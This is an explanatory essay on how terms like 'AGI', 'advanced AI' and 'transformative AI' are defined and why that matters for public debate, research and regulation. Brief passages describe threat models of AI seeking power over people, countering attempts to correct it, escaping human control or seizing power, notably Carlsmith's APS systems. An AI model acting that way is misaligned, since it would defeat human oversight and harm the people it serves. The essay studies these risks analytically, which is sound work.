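Loose terms also help people work together when they disagree about details. Political theorists call such a term an "empty signifier". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes it as a word with so little fixed meaning that it can unify different political demands. A petition about the safety of advanced AI can attract people who worry about jobs, others who worry about engineered pandemics and others who worry about losing control of AI, even if they could never agree on which systems count as advanced. Loose terms may also help research fields. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and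 colleagues, 2019) quotes a remark, credited there to the computer scientist Philip Agre, that the lack of an accepted definition of AI "probably has helped the field to grow, blossom, and advance".

In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas argues that the lack of a settled definition doesn't make "AGI" meaningless or unfit for public debate. People also disagree about what "the environment" and "energy" cover, but nobody concludes that environmental policy and energy policy are meaningless. He adds that a precise term chosen too early can be wrong, and that a wrong term is hard to remove once legislators have written it into law.

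The comparison works well for naming a subject but less well for writing rules about it. An environmental regulator usually fines a factory for exceeding a limit on a particular pollutant, such as sulphur dioxide, which can be measured without defining "the environment". Maas himself accepts that broad terms such as "AGI" make it hard to write legal duties that cover neither too much nor too little. He also suspects that the many competing definitions may reflect real confusion about the concept. "Energy" doesn't have that problem, since physicists know exactly what energy is and the arguments about energy policy are over what to include.

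### What a loose term hides

People can use the same word for years without noticing that they mean different things by it. In October 2025 a survey team asked 500 American adults whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured. Second Raven reports in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* that most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, but others had thought of search algorithms, fitness trackers or something futuristic.

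They had also judged AI in different ways. Of those who considered only its effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Of those who also considered society, 31% said the benefits were greater and 39% disagreed. The data don't support Second Raven's conclusion that people's answers depended entirely on what they had in mind, because people who already dislike AI may be more likely to bring up society. But the headline figure of 50% clearly combines answers to different questions, even though "AI" is a far more familiar word than "AGI".

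A loose claim can also be impossible to check. The guide to policy terms suggests asking what percentage of existing systems count as "advanced", and what percentage will in a few years. Someone who can't answer has made a claim that no evidence could refute. If they predict that advanced AI will transform medicine and medicine stays the same, they can reply that the AI wasn't advanced enough yet.

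Speakers can exploit this freedom. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni coined "glosslighting" for the practice of giving a familiar word a narrow technical definition while benefiting from what the audience takes it to mean. "Alignment" suggests harmony between AI and human values, but the technical work usually optimises something much narrower, such as a model of which answers people prefer. When someone challenges the broad meaning, the speaker can fall back on the narrow one. Another of their examples is "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", which popularised prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Despite its title, the paper left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'". Glosslighting doesn't require an intention to deceive, only that the ambiguity is useful and its effects are foreseeable.

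These words all have technical definitions, so adding a definition doesn't by itself prevent the trick. A speaker may even retreat to a definition given in a footnote. A definition helps only if the audience hears it along with the claim. "AGI" isn't among their main examples, and unlike those words, it has no single technical meaning, which gives speakers more room for the trick. For example, OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at work, while the company reportedly agreed with Microsoft on a test of $100 billion in profits.

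### The case against AGI as a research goal

A term that only causes confusion in conversation may do more damage when a whole field organises its work around it. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues make this case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, including the illusion of consensus.

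Some of the traps come from vagueness. If nobody has specified what AGI is, no experiment can count against the claim that a new model is a step towards it. Researchers can look at their results first and choose an impressive interpretation afterwards, so exploratory work can pass for confirmation of a theory. "General" is no clearer than "intelligence". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that people in machine learning mean by it, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts and performance that people find surprising. Calling a system general also lets its makers postpone deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "generality debt", after the technical debt that programmers build up with quick fixes. The label makes testing harder too, since an engineer can't test a product under normal operating conditions if it is supposed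 to work in all conditions.

Other traps would remain even if everyone agreed on a precise definition. Anyone who defines AGI by economically valuable work, for example, has decided that economic value matters most, which is a political and ethical choice even though it looks technical. A goal can also become dominant for reasons unrelated to its merit. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because suitable hardware happened to be available, and researchers now chase top scores on popular tests because high scores bring money and reputation. The few companies that can afford the computing power largely set the goal for everyone else, including people in the professions that AGI is supposed to replace. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one, and having a wider range of people choose them.

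They also consider the reply that researchers should keep AGI as a goal but define it better. Their example of a serious attempt is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which separates several disagreements that older definitions ran together. They concede that some version of AGI might avoid the traps, but argue that people like AGI as a goal largely because it offers the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the word now has such strong cultural associations that no definition, however careful, will stop people from projecting utopias and catastrophes onto it.

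This last point is their best answer to the reply, and glosslighting supports it, since audiences often take a word in its familiar sense even when a footnote defines it differently. Their alternative is less convincing. They say that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is looser than any published definition of AGI and rules out very little. OpenAI says it is developing AGI for the benefit of all, so it could adopt the new goal without changing any of its projects.

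Maas also argues for keeping the word as a name for what the leading companies are trying to build, because without a name the public can hardly debate whether it wants them to succeed or what guarantees to demand. This reason applies even to people who think AGI is impossible. But he warns that constant talk of AGI can make it seem inevitable, so that people discuss how to cope with it and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. His argument is compatible with the critique, because researchers who refuse to adopt AGI as their own goal can still need the word to object when others pursue it.

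### The industry's retreat from "AGI"

In 2025 some AI company leaders began to criticize the term "AGI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", but by August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term". Goldman (2025) reports in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, then later urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

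The complaints continued into 2026. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* lists several. Marc Benioff of Salesforce called talk of AGI marketing "hypnosis", Daniela Amodei of Anthropic called the term "outdated", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking". But executives at Anthropic and DeepMind still described themselves as "AGI-pilled", according to Goldman, though even insiders disagree about whether that means believing AGI is imminent or only that models will keep improving.

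Observers have offered several explanations. Goldman gives most weight to OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in early August 2025, which disappointed people who had expected a breakthrough. The timing fits Altman's remark, but the release doesn't explain why Dario Amodei disliked the term, because he already did when he was predicting that "powerful AI" could arrive by 2027.

Gizmodo gives a simpler explanation, that large language models can't reach AGI and the industry was backing away from a promise it couldn't keep. Some executives may have believed this at the time, but the claim about the technology looks much less plausible now, because systems built on language models have improved enormously.

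Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, thinks Altman is trying to avoid regulation while OpenAI continues to build ever more powerful models. He compares Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is a drug. Companies did stop using the term while still pursuing the same goal, but avoiding the term would not exempt them from the EU's AI Act, which regulates "general-purpose AI". Tegmark's explanation is more plausible for laws that don't exist yet, because voters are less likely to demand rules for something that has no name.

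Investors could have pushed in either direction. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise of transformative effects as central to the companies' pitch to investors, while a market strategist told Goldman that markets reward execution, not "someday superintelligence" narratives. OpenAI also had its own reason for caution, because declaring AGI would have had consequences under its contract with Microsoft.

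All these explanations rest on guesses about leaders' motives, which probably differed. The plainest is Toner's, that the word no longer pointed in a clear direction. A company that sincerely believes this should replace "AGI" with something clearer. OpenAI partly did so when it began talking about AI that can do research autonomously, which is much easier to recognise. Others have switched to terms with the same problem. Daniel Saks, who runs the AI company Landbase, told Goldman that the future lies in models that are superhuman in particular fields. The article calls such models "domain-specific 'superintelligences'", a label that would also fit the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997.

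### How much wording changes what people think

People who recommend "advanced AI" as the neutral choice assume that the choice of term affects listeners. Researchers could test this by giving people the same passage with a randomly chosen term ("AI", "advanced AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence") and comparing their opinions afterwards. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment in 2025 or 2026.

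The Future of Life Institute used several terms in a 2025 poll of Americans. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49% expected "expert-level" AI within two years and 49% expected "superhuman" AI within five. Respondents evidently took the two phrases to mean different things, but that doesn't show whether either phrase made them more worried.

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues gave each of 397 people, mostly in Britain, one of ten names for a decision-making system, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", with no other description. The name accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, which isn't surprising, since nearly everyone has used a computer but few people have knowingly used a "sophisticated statistical model". It also accounted for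 18% of the variation in how competent people thought the system was, 14% for how controllable and 11% for how complex. But the name made no significant difference when participants judged whether the system or a human would be better at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

Langer and colleagues then put six of the names into short workplace stories for another 622 people. In one story a system assigned maintenance work, and in the other it evaluated an employee's calls with customers. Overall, people trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" that did the same thing. They also rated an "algorithm" as fairer. The name had no significant effect on their answers to seven questions about whether the procedure was just. Participants knew almost nothing else about the system, so the name probably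 had more influence than it would in a long article or a briefing.

In a nationally representative survey of 2,000 Americans, GovAI (2019, *Appendix C*), a research centre on AI governance, found that wording affected what people pictured more than what they wanted done. Whether the question mentioned "AI", "robots" or both made no significant difference to how strongly people agreed that the technology needs careful management. But when the survey asked which of ten products used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", the choice of term changed the answers for nine of the products, including Google Search and driverless cars.

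The same respondents supported developing "high-level machine intelligence" less than developing "AI", by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. This is the closest thing to a comparison between "AI" and "AGI", and the difference is modest. Wording alone doesn't explain it, because the two terms refer to different technologies and a person can reasonably want one more than the other.

More recent evidence suggests that what a text says matters more than its style. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had 718 Americans read articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions used humanlike language, such as "how they think", and the others described the same facts in mechanical terms. The researchers measured 13 opinions before and after the reading, including views on job replacement and loss of control. When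 they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 opinions and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read unedited warnings about catastrophic risks, and afterwards had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their view of AI's effect on society had changed than if it hadn't. Hou and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of one reading session, so years of exposure to humanlike language might still matter. They also didn't vary the name of the technology. Still, their results give some reason to think that speakers would do better to spend less time choosing between "advanced" and "powerful" and more time explaining which abilities and dangers they mean.

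There is less evidence about policymakers. Krafft and colleagues compared the definitions that policymakers and AI researchers use, but didn't test how wording affects policymakers. In a survey of 86 AI researchers, 65% preferred definitions about reasoning correctly or achieving goals well, with no comparison to people. (An earlier survey of 98 researchers gave a similar figure, 72%, but only 18 of them had written a definition.) In 40 policy documents, by contrast, 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

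The difference can affect which systems a rule covers. About 80% of researchers in the larger survey agreed that automated licence-plate readers are AI, but city employees in an earlier study hadn't classed them that way. Krafft and colleagues feared that definitions that compare AI to humans would lead officials to worry about hypothetical machines and neglect the ones already in use. They didn't show that this happened, and their concern is partly out of date because today's chatbots fit many of the definitions that sounded futuristic in 2019. But officials who don't think of their city's licence-plate readers as AI could still overlook them when writing its AI policy.

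### A rule, and three sentences to try it on

A loose term is good enough if the sentence is true, and its audience should respond in the same way, whichever meaning a reasonable listener gives the term. Otherwise, the speaker should replace the term or add the detail that matters. A quick check is to substitute a weak definition and a strong one. For "advanced AI", the weak one could be Dafoe's (AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2018), and the strong one could be AI that outperforms the best experts at everything.

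A loose term is good enough in "Our institute studies the safety of advanced AI." A listener learns roughly what the institute does under either definition and doesn't have to act on that information. A more precise description might even be worse, since the institute would have to revise it every time the models improved.

"Advanced AI" is too loose a term for the claim "Advanced AI is still years away". The claim is false on the weak definition, because anyone with a phone can use such a system today, but it may be true on the strong one. The speaker should name the ability they have in mind, for example "AI that can run a company without human help is still years away", so that people who disagree are at least disagreeing about the same thing.

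"Governments should pause the development of advanced AI" is a harder case because it depends on who is using the sentence. On a placard, the loose term is useful because it lets people who fear for their jobs march with people who fear for humanity. Marchers who help write a bill would need to replace the term, because a government carrying out the demand would have to choose a meaning. The weak definition would halt work on nearly every language model, including many that the marchers use and like, while the strong one might not halt anything until very late.

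## Choosing what the definition should rest on

People who want to replace the term "advanced AI" in a bill have to decide what kind of fact will settle whether a system counts. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* sorts definitions by four bases: what the system is like, how its makers built it, how it has affected society, and which dangerous things it can do. Which basis suits someone depends on whether they want to build advanced AI, study its effects or regulate it. The choice of definition can matter even for plain "AI". One study cited in the paper found that the definition of AI research affects how people measure countries' achievements, and so which country appears to be ahead.

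### The four bases

The most familiar terms describe a system's form, such as how general, autonomous or humanlike it is. They include strong AI, human-level AI, AGI, superintelligence and general-purpose AI. These terms suit people who want to build AI, because they describe a goal without prescribing a method. Their main weakness is that a system can change society or cause a disaster without being general or humanlike. Maas warns that officials who wait for "real AGI" may always see it as just around the corner and never as already in use.

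Other terms describe how the system is built. Maas counts at least 11 proposed routes. "Prosaic AGI" would come from existing techniques, without new ideas about how intelligence works. "Whole-brain emulation" would copy the workings of a brain in software. "Seed AI" would start with modest capabilities and improve itself. Definitions of frontier AI by training compute, such as more than 10^26 operations, also belong here. These terms are useful to builders, and sometimes to regulators worried about a particular technique.

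But a definition by route is only as good as the guess about which route will work. The guess also affects which policies seem relevant. Someone who expects advanced AI to come from brain implants will worry about consent and about employers monitoring workers' brains. Someone who expects a sudden scientific breakthrough by a small team will see little point in controlling large computing clusters. Training compute is also an unreliable proxy because a dangerous model can fall below the threshold if developers learn to produce the same abilities with less compute.

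Definitions based on AI's effect on society suit people who study its consequences, since they allow comparisons with electricity or the steam engine. "Transformative AI" is the best-known example. Maas also counts the AGI definition in OpenAI's charter as one, because it depends on economic competitiveness. Their main weakness is that people may be able to apply them only in retrospect, when it is too late to regulate.

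The last basis is a list of critical abilities, such as hacking, deceiving people, designing weapons or escaping human control. One example is "uncontrollable AI", which AISafety.info defines as AI that can counter any measure people take to correct or restrict it. Such a system might be just an extremely good hacker. Maas considers critical abilities the most promising basis for regulators, who can act on an ability before anyone has used it to do harm. But nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance, so the definition may not cover a new one.

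The categories overlap. Maas files "seed AI" under routes, but the term also describes an ability, since a seed AI needs enough skill at AI programming to start improving itself. He also files some abilities that aren't dangerous in themselves, such as automating science, with the dangerous ones.

### Comparing AI with past revolutions

As Karnofsky (2016) explains in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he arrived at his definition of transformative AI by asking what the most significant developments in history had been and whether AI could compare. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions because both changed the nature of civilisation permanently. He admitted that "comparable to" those revolutions left a lot of room for judgment, so he added a longer definition. AI is transformative under the longer version if at least one of these descriptions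 fits it:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a technology for surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

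The description about jobs is the most precise. It refers to the jobs of a fixed year, so the target doesn't move when people who lose their jobs find new kinds of work. It also requires only that AI can do the work, not that anyone uses it to do so. The other two descriptions still rely on the phrase "comparable to" the industrial revolution, which the longer definition was supposed to clarify.

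Karnofsky expected nearly anything that qualified as AGI to be transformative, but he thought AI could also be transformative without being AGI. In one of his examples, a system reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technological development as much as the industrial revolution did, but is bad at most other things.

People who heard the definition usually imagined too small a change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser partly blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the original industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the supposed second and third industrial revolutions.

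Even so, people can disagree about how large a change the comparison with the industrial revolution requires. By some estimates the world economy grew a little less than threefold between 1760 and 1840, the revolution's usual dates, but about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. A critic could say that computers have already helped to cause a transition at least as large. The best reply is that "industrial revolution" can also mean the shift to continuous growth that began in those years and never stopped. In that sense, the growth since 1940 is part of the industrial revolution, and transformative AI would have to cause another break of the same kind. Anyone who uses the comparison should say which sense they mean, because software has arguably already met the standard if the term covers only the growth between 1760 and 1840.

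Later writers have also changed the definition while crediting it to Karnofsky. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford, says that he requires the transition to happen "over a much shorter time period" than the earlier revolutions. His 2016 definitions contain no such condition, so AI that remade civilisation over 200 years would meet his definition but not the white paper's.

### Tenfold growth

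Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, needed a more measurable definition for her 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She defined transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy". In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said the economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

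These numbers follow from compound growth. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% a year, close to the world's present rate, output doubles in 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30% a year, it doubles in 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. After a decade, an economy growing at 3% is about a third larger, while one growing at 30% is nearly 14 times as large.

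The figure of ten comes from the industrial revolution. In the Hear This Idea episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu estimates that it made growth about ten times faster, or slightly more. A second acceleration of the same size would therefore be a reasonable numerical version of Karnofsky's comparison, though still an approximate one. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* gives Cotra's threshold as growth of about 20–30% a year. At 20%, the economy doubles every 3.8 years, and growth is closer to seven times the present rate than ten. A forecaster would have to choose a number within that range.

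Another way to measure the effect is by how much work AI takes over. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defined transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least 50% of economically useful work. Karnofsky's description about jobs is similar, but it requires only that AI can do the work, not that it has replaced the workers. The survey's definition covers both AGI and a large collection of narrow programs that together do half the work. Because this made the target ambiguous, the survey asked about several scenarios separately.

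### Why effects are hard to use

New technologies usually take decades to affect growth. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920. The steam engine added only 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years, then 0.38% for another 20. A new technology may even slow growth at first, while businesses pay to reorganise around it. AI could spread faster than electricity did, since a company can copy software instantly. But if AI only counts as transformative once it has produced 30% growth, nobody could confirm that transformative AI exists until well after its makers finished it.

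The delay also depends on employers and regulators, as it does under Nadella's test of 10% growth. Even if growth accelerated, economists would have to work out how much of the acceleration was due to software, which is already essential to most of the economy, as are electricity and roads.

Cotra's full wording, which Maas quotes, deals with most of the problem of adoption. Her definition assumes that people use the software "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". The potential to cause such growth is therefore enough, so a model that has never been released can qualify. She described this to Filan as a thought experiment in which someone drops the model into today's world, and the economy doubles within a couple of years and keeps accelerating. But nobody can observe this hypothetical growth. Economists would have to estimate it, and they disagree widely. The wording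 also leaves open whether using an AI doctor is "profitable" where the law forbids it.

A more serious objection is that a definition based on growth can miss the events people most fear. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output was roughly on its old trend and didn't take off until about 1850. The people they conquered had lost control of their future long before the growth rate changed. An AI system might likewise seize power, or help a small group do so, before it contributed much to the economy. Toner reports that some of the people who have thought most about this expect huge transformations that may not show up as dramatic changes in economic statistics, so she prefers indicators such as energy use.

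Cotra's clarification partly answers this objection, because a system that could have caused rapid growth still counts if it causes a catastrophe first. But a system that could design a deadly virus and do nothing else could not make the economy grow ten times faster, so it wouldn't count however many people it killed. The definition also misses slow change. If the world economy grew 1% a year, it would be about four and a half times as large after 150 years, and AI could have taken over most important decisions by then without ever being "transformative".

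### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single bar. They argue that what transformative changes have in common is that they are *practically irreversible*, meaning that no motivated group could reverse them with the will, knowledge and resources it has. For example, an attempt to abolish electricity now would probably kill a great many people. Transformations then differ in how many parts of life they affect and how extreme they are, which gives three levels:

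| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Measures of human progress and well-being change radically, or trends that seemed irreversible reverse | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

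The scheme can cause confusion because its middle level uses Karnofsky's term, "transformative AI", for a smaller change than he meant. His transformative AI corresponds to *radically* transformative AI in this scheme. Someone who reads that transformative AI is near should check whether the writer means a change on the scale of electricity or of the industrial revolution.

The narrow level is useful because it includes changes that might not show up in growth figures. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI surveillance could permanently change policing and the power of the state, even without further technical advances. But irreversibility alone is a weak requirement. One of their examples is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists have been stuck with since the 1870s. They don't specify how important a domain has to be before an irreversible change to it counts as transformative.

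They define all three levels by a system's potential, because nobody can be certain of its effects beforehand. Like Cotra's clarification, this avoids the wait for confirmation, but it leaves people to argue about what a system might do. It also lets forecasters consider whether radically transformative AI could arrive without the lower levels coming first as a warning.

### Defining AI by what it can do

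Even Cotra had to translate her definition into abilities before she could forecast anything. Her example, as AISafety.info describes it, is a "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs. She told Filan that such a program would be sufficient for transformative growth but probably not necessary, since a model could be superhuman at some tasks and have gaps in others. Other writers define their terms by abilities from the start.

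Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, chose the abilities that one particular danger requires. He was interested in AI that seeks power over people because power would help it achieve its goals. A nuclear meltdown does terrible damage, but the radiation isn't trying to spread. A capable system with the wrong goals might actively work against the people trying to stop it. He calls the systems that could do this APS systems, after three properties:

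- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

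All three matter to his argument. A program that predicts protein structures better than any biologist has no plans to carry out, and a system that plans without a model of what power would let it do has no reason to pursue power. The definition doesn't require AGI, because a system could outdo the best humans at persuasion and strategy while being bad at most jobs. It doesn't require bad intentions either, since APS systems are only the first step in Carlsmith's six-step argument and he assigns a separate probability to their goals going wrong.

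The definition isn't precise enough to apply mechanically. People could disagree about which tasks bring "significant power" and how accurate a system's model of the world has to be, and Carlsmith warns that his imprecise concepts might mislead. The definition also covers only the danger it was designed for. An AI that gives terrorists the recipe for a pathogen but never makes plans of its own is not an APS system, so a law limited to APS systems would not cover it.

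Karnofsky also later shifted his focus from AI's effects towards its abilities. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he loosely describes transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". He then concentrates on PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), which is AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He argues that such AI would be enough for an explosive impact even if it fell short of AGI.

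PASTA is easier to picture than a new industrial revolution, but two parts of the definition are unclear. The first is how large the speed-up must be. Computers already do most of the calculation, simulation and illustration that scientists once did by hand, and automation might continue at a similar pace without an explosion in scientific progress. The second is whether "all the human activities" includes handling test tubes and building equipment. If it does, PASTA needs robots, or at least control over machines that can do laboratory work.

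Cotra later lowered the requirement to something less than PASTA, as *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) explains. She had originally imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She came to think that automating most of the work in machine-learning research would be enough if it made AI progress many times faster, because the faster progress would soon produce AI that could automate the rest of science. For example, if human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, they would need only one year with AI that made them ten times faster.

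This lower bar came first in her list of reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner, which she ordered roughly by importance. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35% in two years. Some of that increase therefore came from a change in what she thought would be enough, rather than from evidence of faster technical progress.

### Naming the milestone

The milestones that Toner proposes in place of "AGI" go further in the same direction, because she chose each one for its consequence:

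- Fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors.
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could destroy jobs permanently because displaced workers would have no new kind of work to move to.
- Self-sufficient AI, which could dispense with people altogether.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

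The word "fully" matters in the first milestone because any steps left to people can limit the speed of research. Suppose AI does 90% of the steps in a research project instantly and people do the other 10% at their usual speed. If the steps have to follow one another, the project goes at most ten times faster. At 99% the limit is a hundred times, and at 100% people no longer limit the speed, though computing power still might. Cotra's "most of the tasks" and Toner's "fully automated" could therefore describe very different rates of progress.

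The milestones also differ in how easy they are to confirm. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects that employees of an AI company could tell fairly easily whether AI had fully automated AI research. Other kinds of automation would be harder to judge, and outsiders might have to wait for evidence if the company didn't release its best models. Moral status is the hardest to confirm, because a system could pass every test of ability and we still wouldn't know whether it was conscious. Performance also doesn't settle Searle's question of whether a system understands.

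### One system under every basis

Imagine a company that has trained a model to do all of its AI research. The model chooses the questions, writes the code, runs the experiments and interprets the results as well as the company's best researchers, and more cheaply. It can't do physical work. The company has tested it but hasn't yet deployed it, even internally. Whether this is "advanced AI" depends on the definition:

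| Basis | Definition | Does the model meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | General-purpose AI | Probably | Research involves many different tasks |
| Form | AGI as Google DeepMind defines it | Unknown | It may be poor at most other cognitive tasks |
| Form | Superintelligence | Not on this evidence | It matches the best researchers in one field |
| Route | Seed AI | Probably | It can improve its successors, if progress doesn't stall |
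| Route | Frontier AI, by training compute | Unknown | Ability doesn't reveal how much compute the company used |
| Effect | AGI in OpenAI's charter | Probably not | Much valuable work is physical |
| Effect | Karnofsky's comparison with past revolutions | Not yet | It has caused no transition |
| Effect | Replacing people in half of useful work | No | It has replaced nobody |
| Effect | Cotra's tenfold growth | Disputed | The growth would come through its successors |
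| Effect | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels | Probably the narrow one, perhaps all three | They count potential |
| Ability | Carlsmith's APS systems | Depends | It is advanced and plans, but may lack strategic awareness |
| Ability | PASTA | No | It automates one field and can't do laboratory work |
| Ability | Fully automated AI research | Yes | This is what it does |
| Ability | AI as adaptable as humans | Unknown | Nobody has tried it on unfamiliar jobs |
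| Ability | Self-sufficient AI | No | People still build its chips and power stations |

Whether a model is transformative under Cotra's definition can depend on whether the effects of the AI it helps create count. AI research is a tiny part of the world economy, so a model that took over all of it, and did nothing else, would add little to output directly. Cotra's later argument counts the model anyway, because it would soon produce AI that could automate everything else. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that growth would rise dramatically if machines fully automated production and could build more of themselves. A model that only does AI research can't do that, so whether it is transformative depends on its successors being able to, and on how long people would take to build the first robots and factories for them.

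A company could investigate whether its model is an APS system. A model that is skilled at AI research and can plan long research projects may or may not understand what it would gain by controlling the company's computers. A regulator worried about loss of control would want to know whether it does before the company deployed it.

An economist studying growth could reasonably ignore the model until it had some effect. A regulator using the same definition would have no grounds to act while the model was still in the laboratory, which may be the best time to act. Even the day before handing all its research over to a machine, the company could truthfully say that it had not built transformative AI in Karnofsky's original sense.

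## Turning a definition into a test

Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Testing whether a particular model meets that definition requires choosing the tasks, finding people to compare the model with and deciding what score is enough. An operational definition makes those choices in advance. Researchers have proposed several. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares three of them and concludes that each measures a different quantity. A model can therefore be close to AGI by one operational definition and far from it by another, even if every tester did the work correctly.

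### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system's performance mainly by comparing it with people who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
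| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a Virtuoso Narrow AI. A general system has to reach that level's standard on most cognitive tasks.

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from nine earlier definitions, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. One is to judge a system by its potential rather than its deployment, so a model can qualify before anyone has released it. Another is "ecological validity", or testing systems on tasks people value in real life.

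They also rate autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an agent. A hospital might let a model only advise doctors even if it could diagnose patients alone, and that decision shouldn't lower the model's ability rating. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that the autonomy levels describe what people let a system do. Neither the ability scale nor the autonomy scale measures how far a system would act on its own initiative, which matters to anyone worried about losing control of it.

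The leading chatbots of 2023 and 2024 rated only "Emerging" because, as METR explains, they were still below the median skilled person in most domains. That rating is now old, and it was more a judgment than a measurement, because Morris and colleagues didn't supply a fixed set of tasks that another laboratory could use to check it.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary, so that a system is either narrow or general. This matters more for jagged systems. Suppose "most tasks" means more than half. A system at the 99th percentile on 55% of tasks and hopeless at the rest would be a Virtuoso AGI, while a system at the 89th percentile on every task would be only a Competent AGI, two levels lower, though many employers would much prefer it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and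 Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. The second system would rank higher on that scale.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a procedure that other researchers could carry out. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

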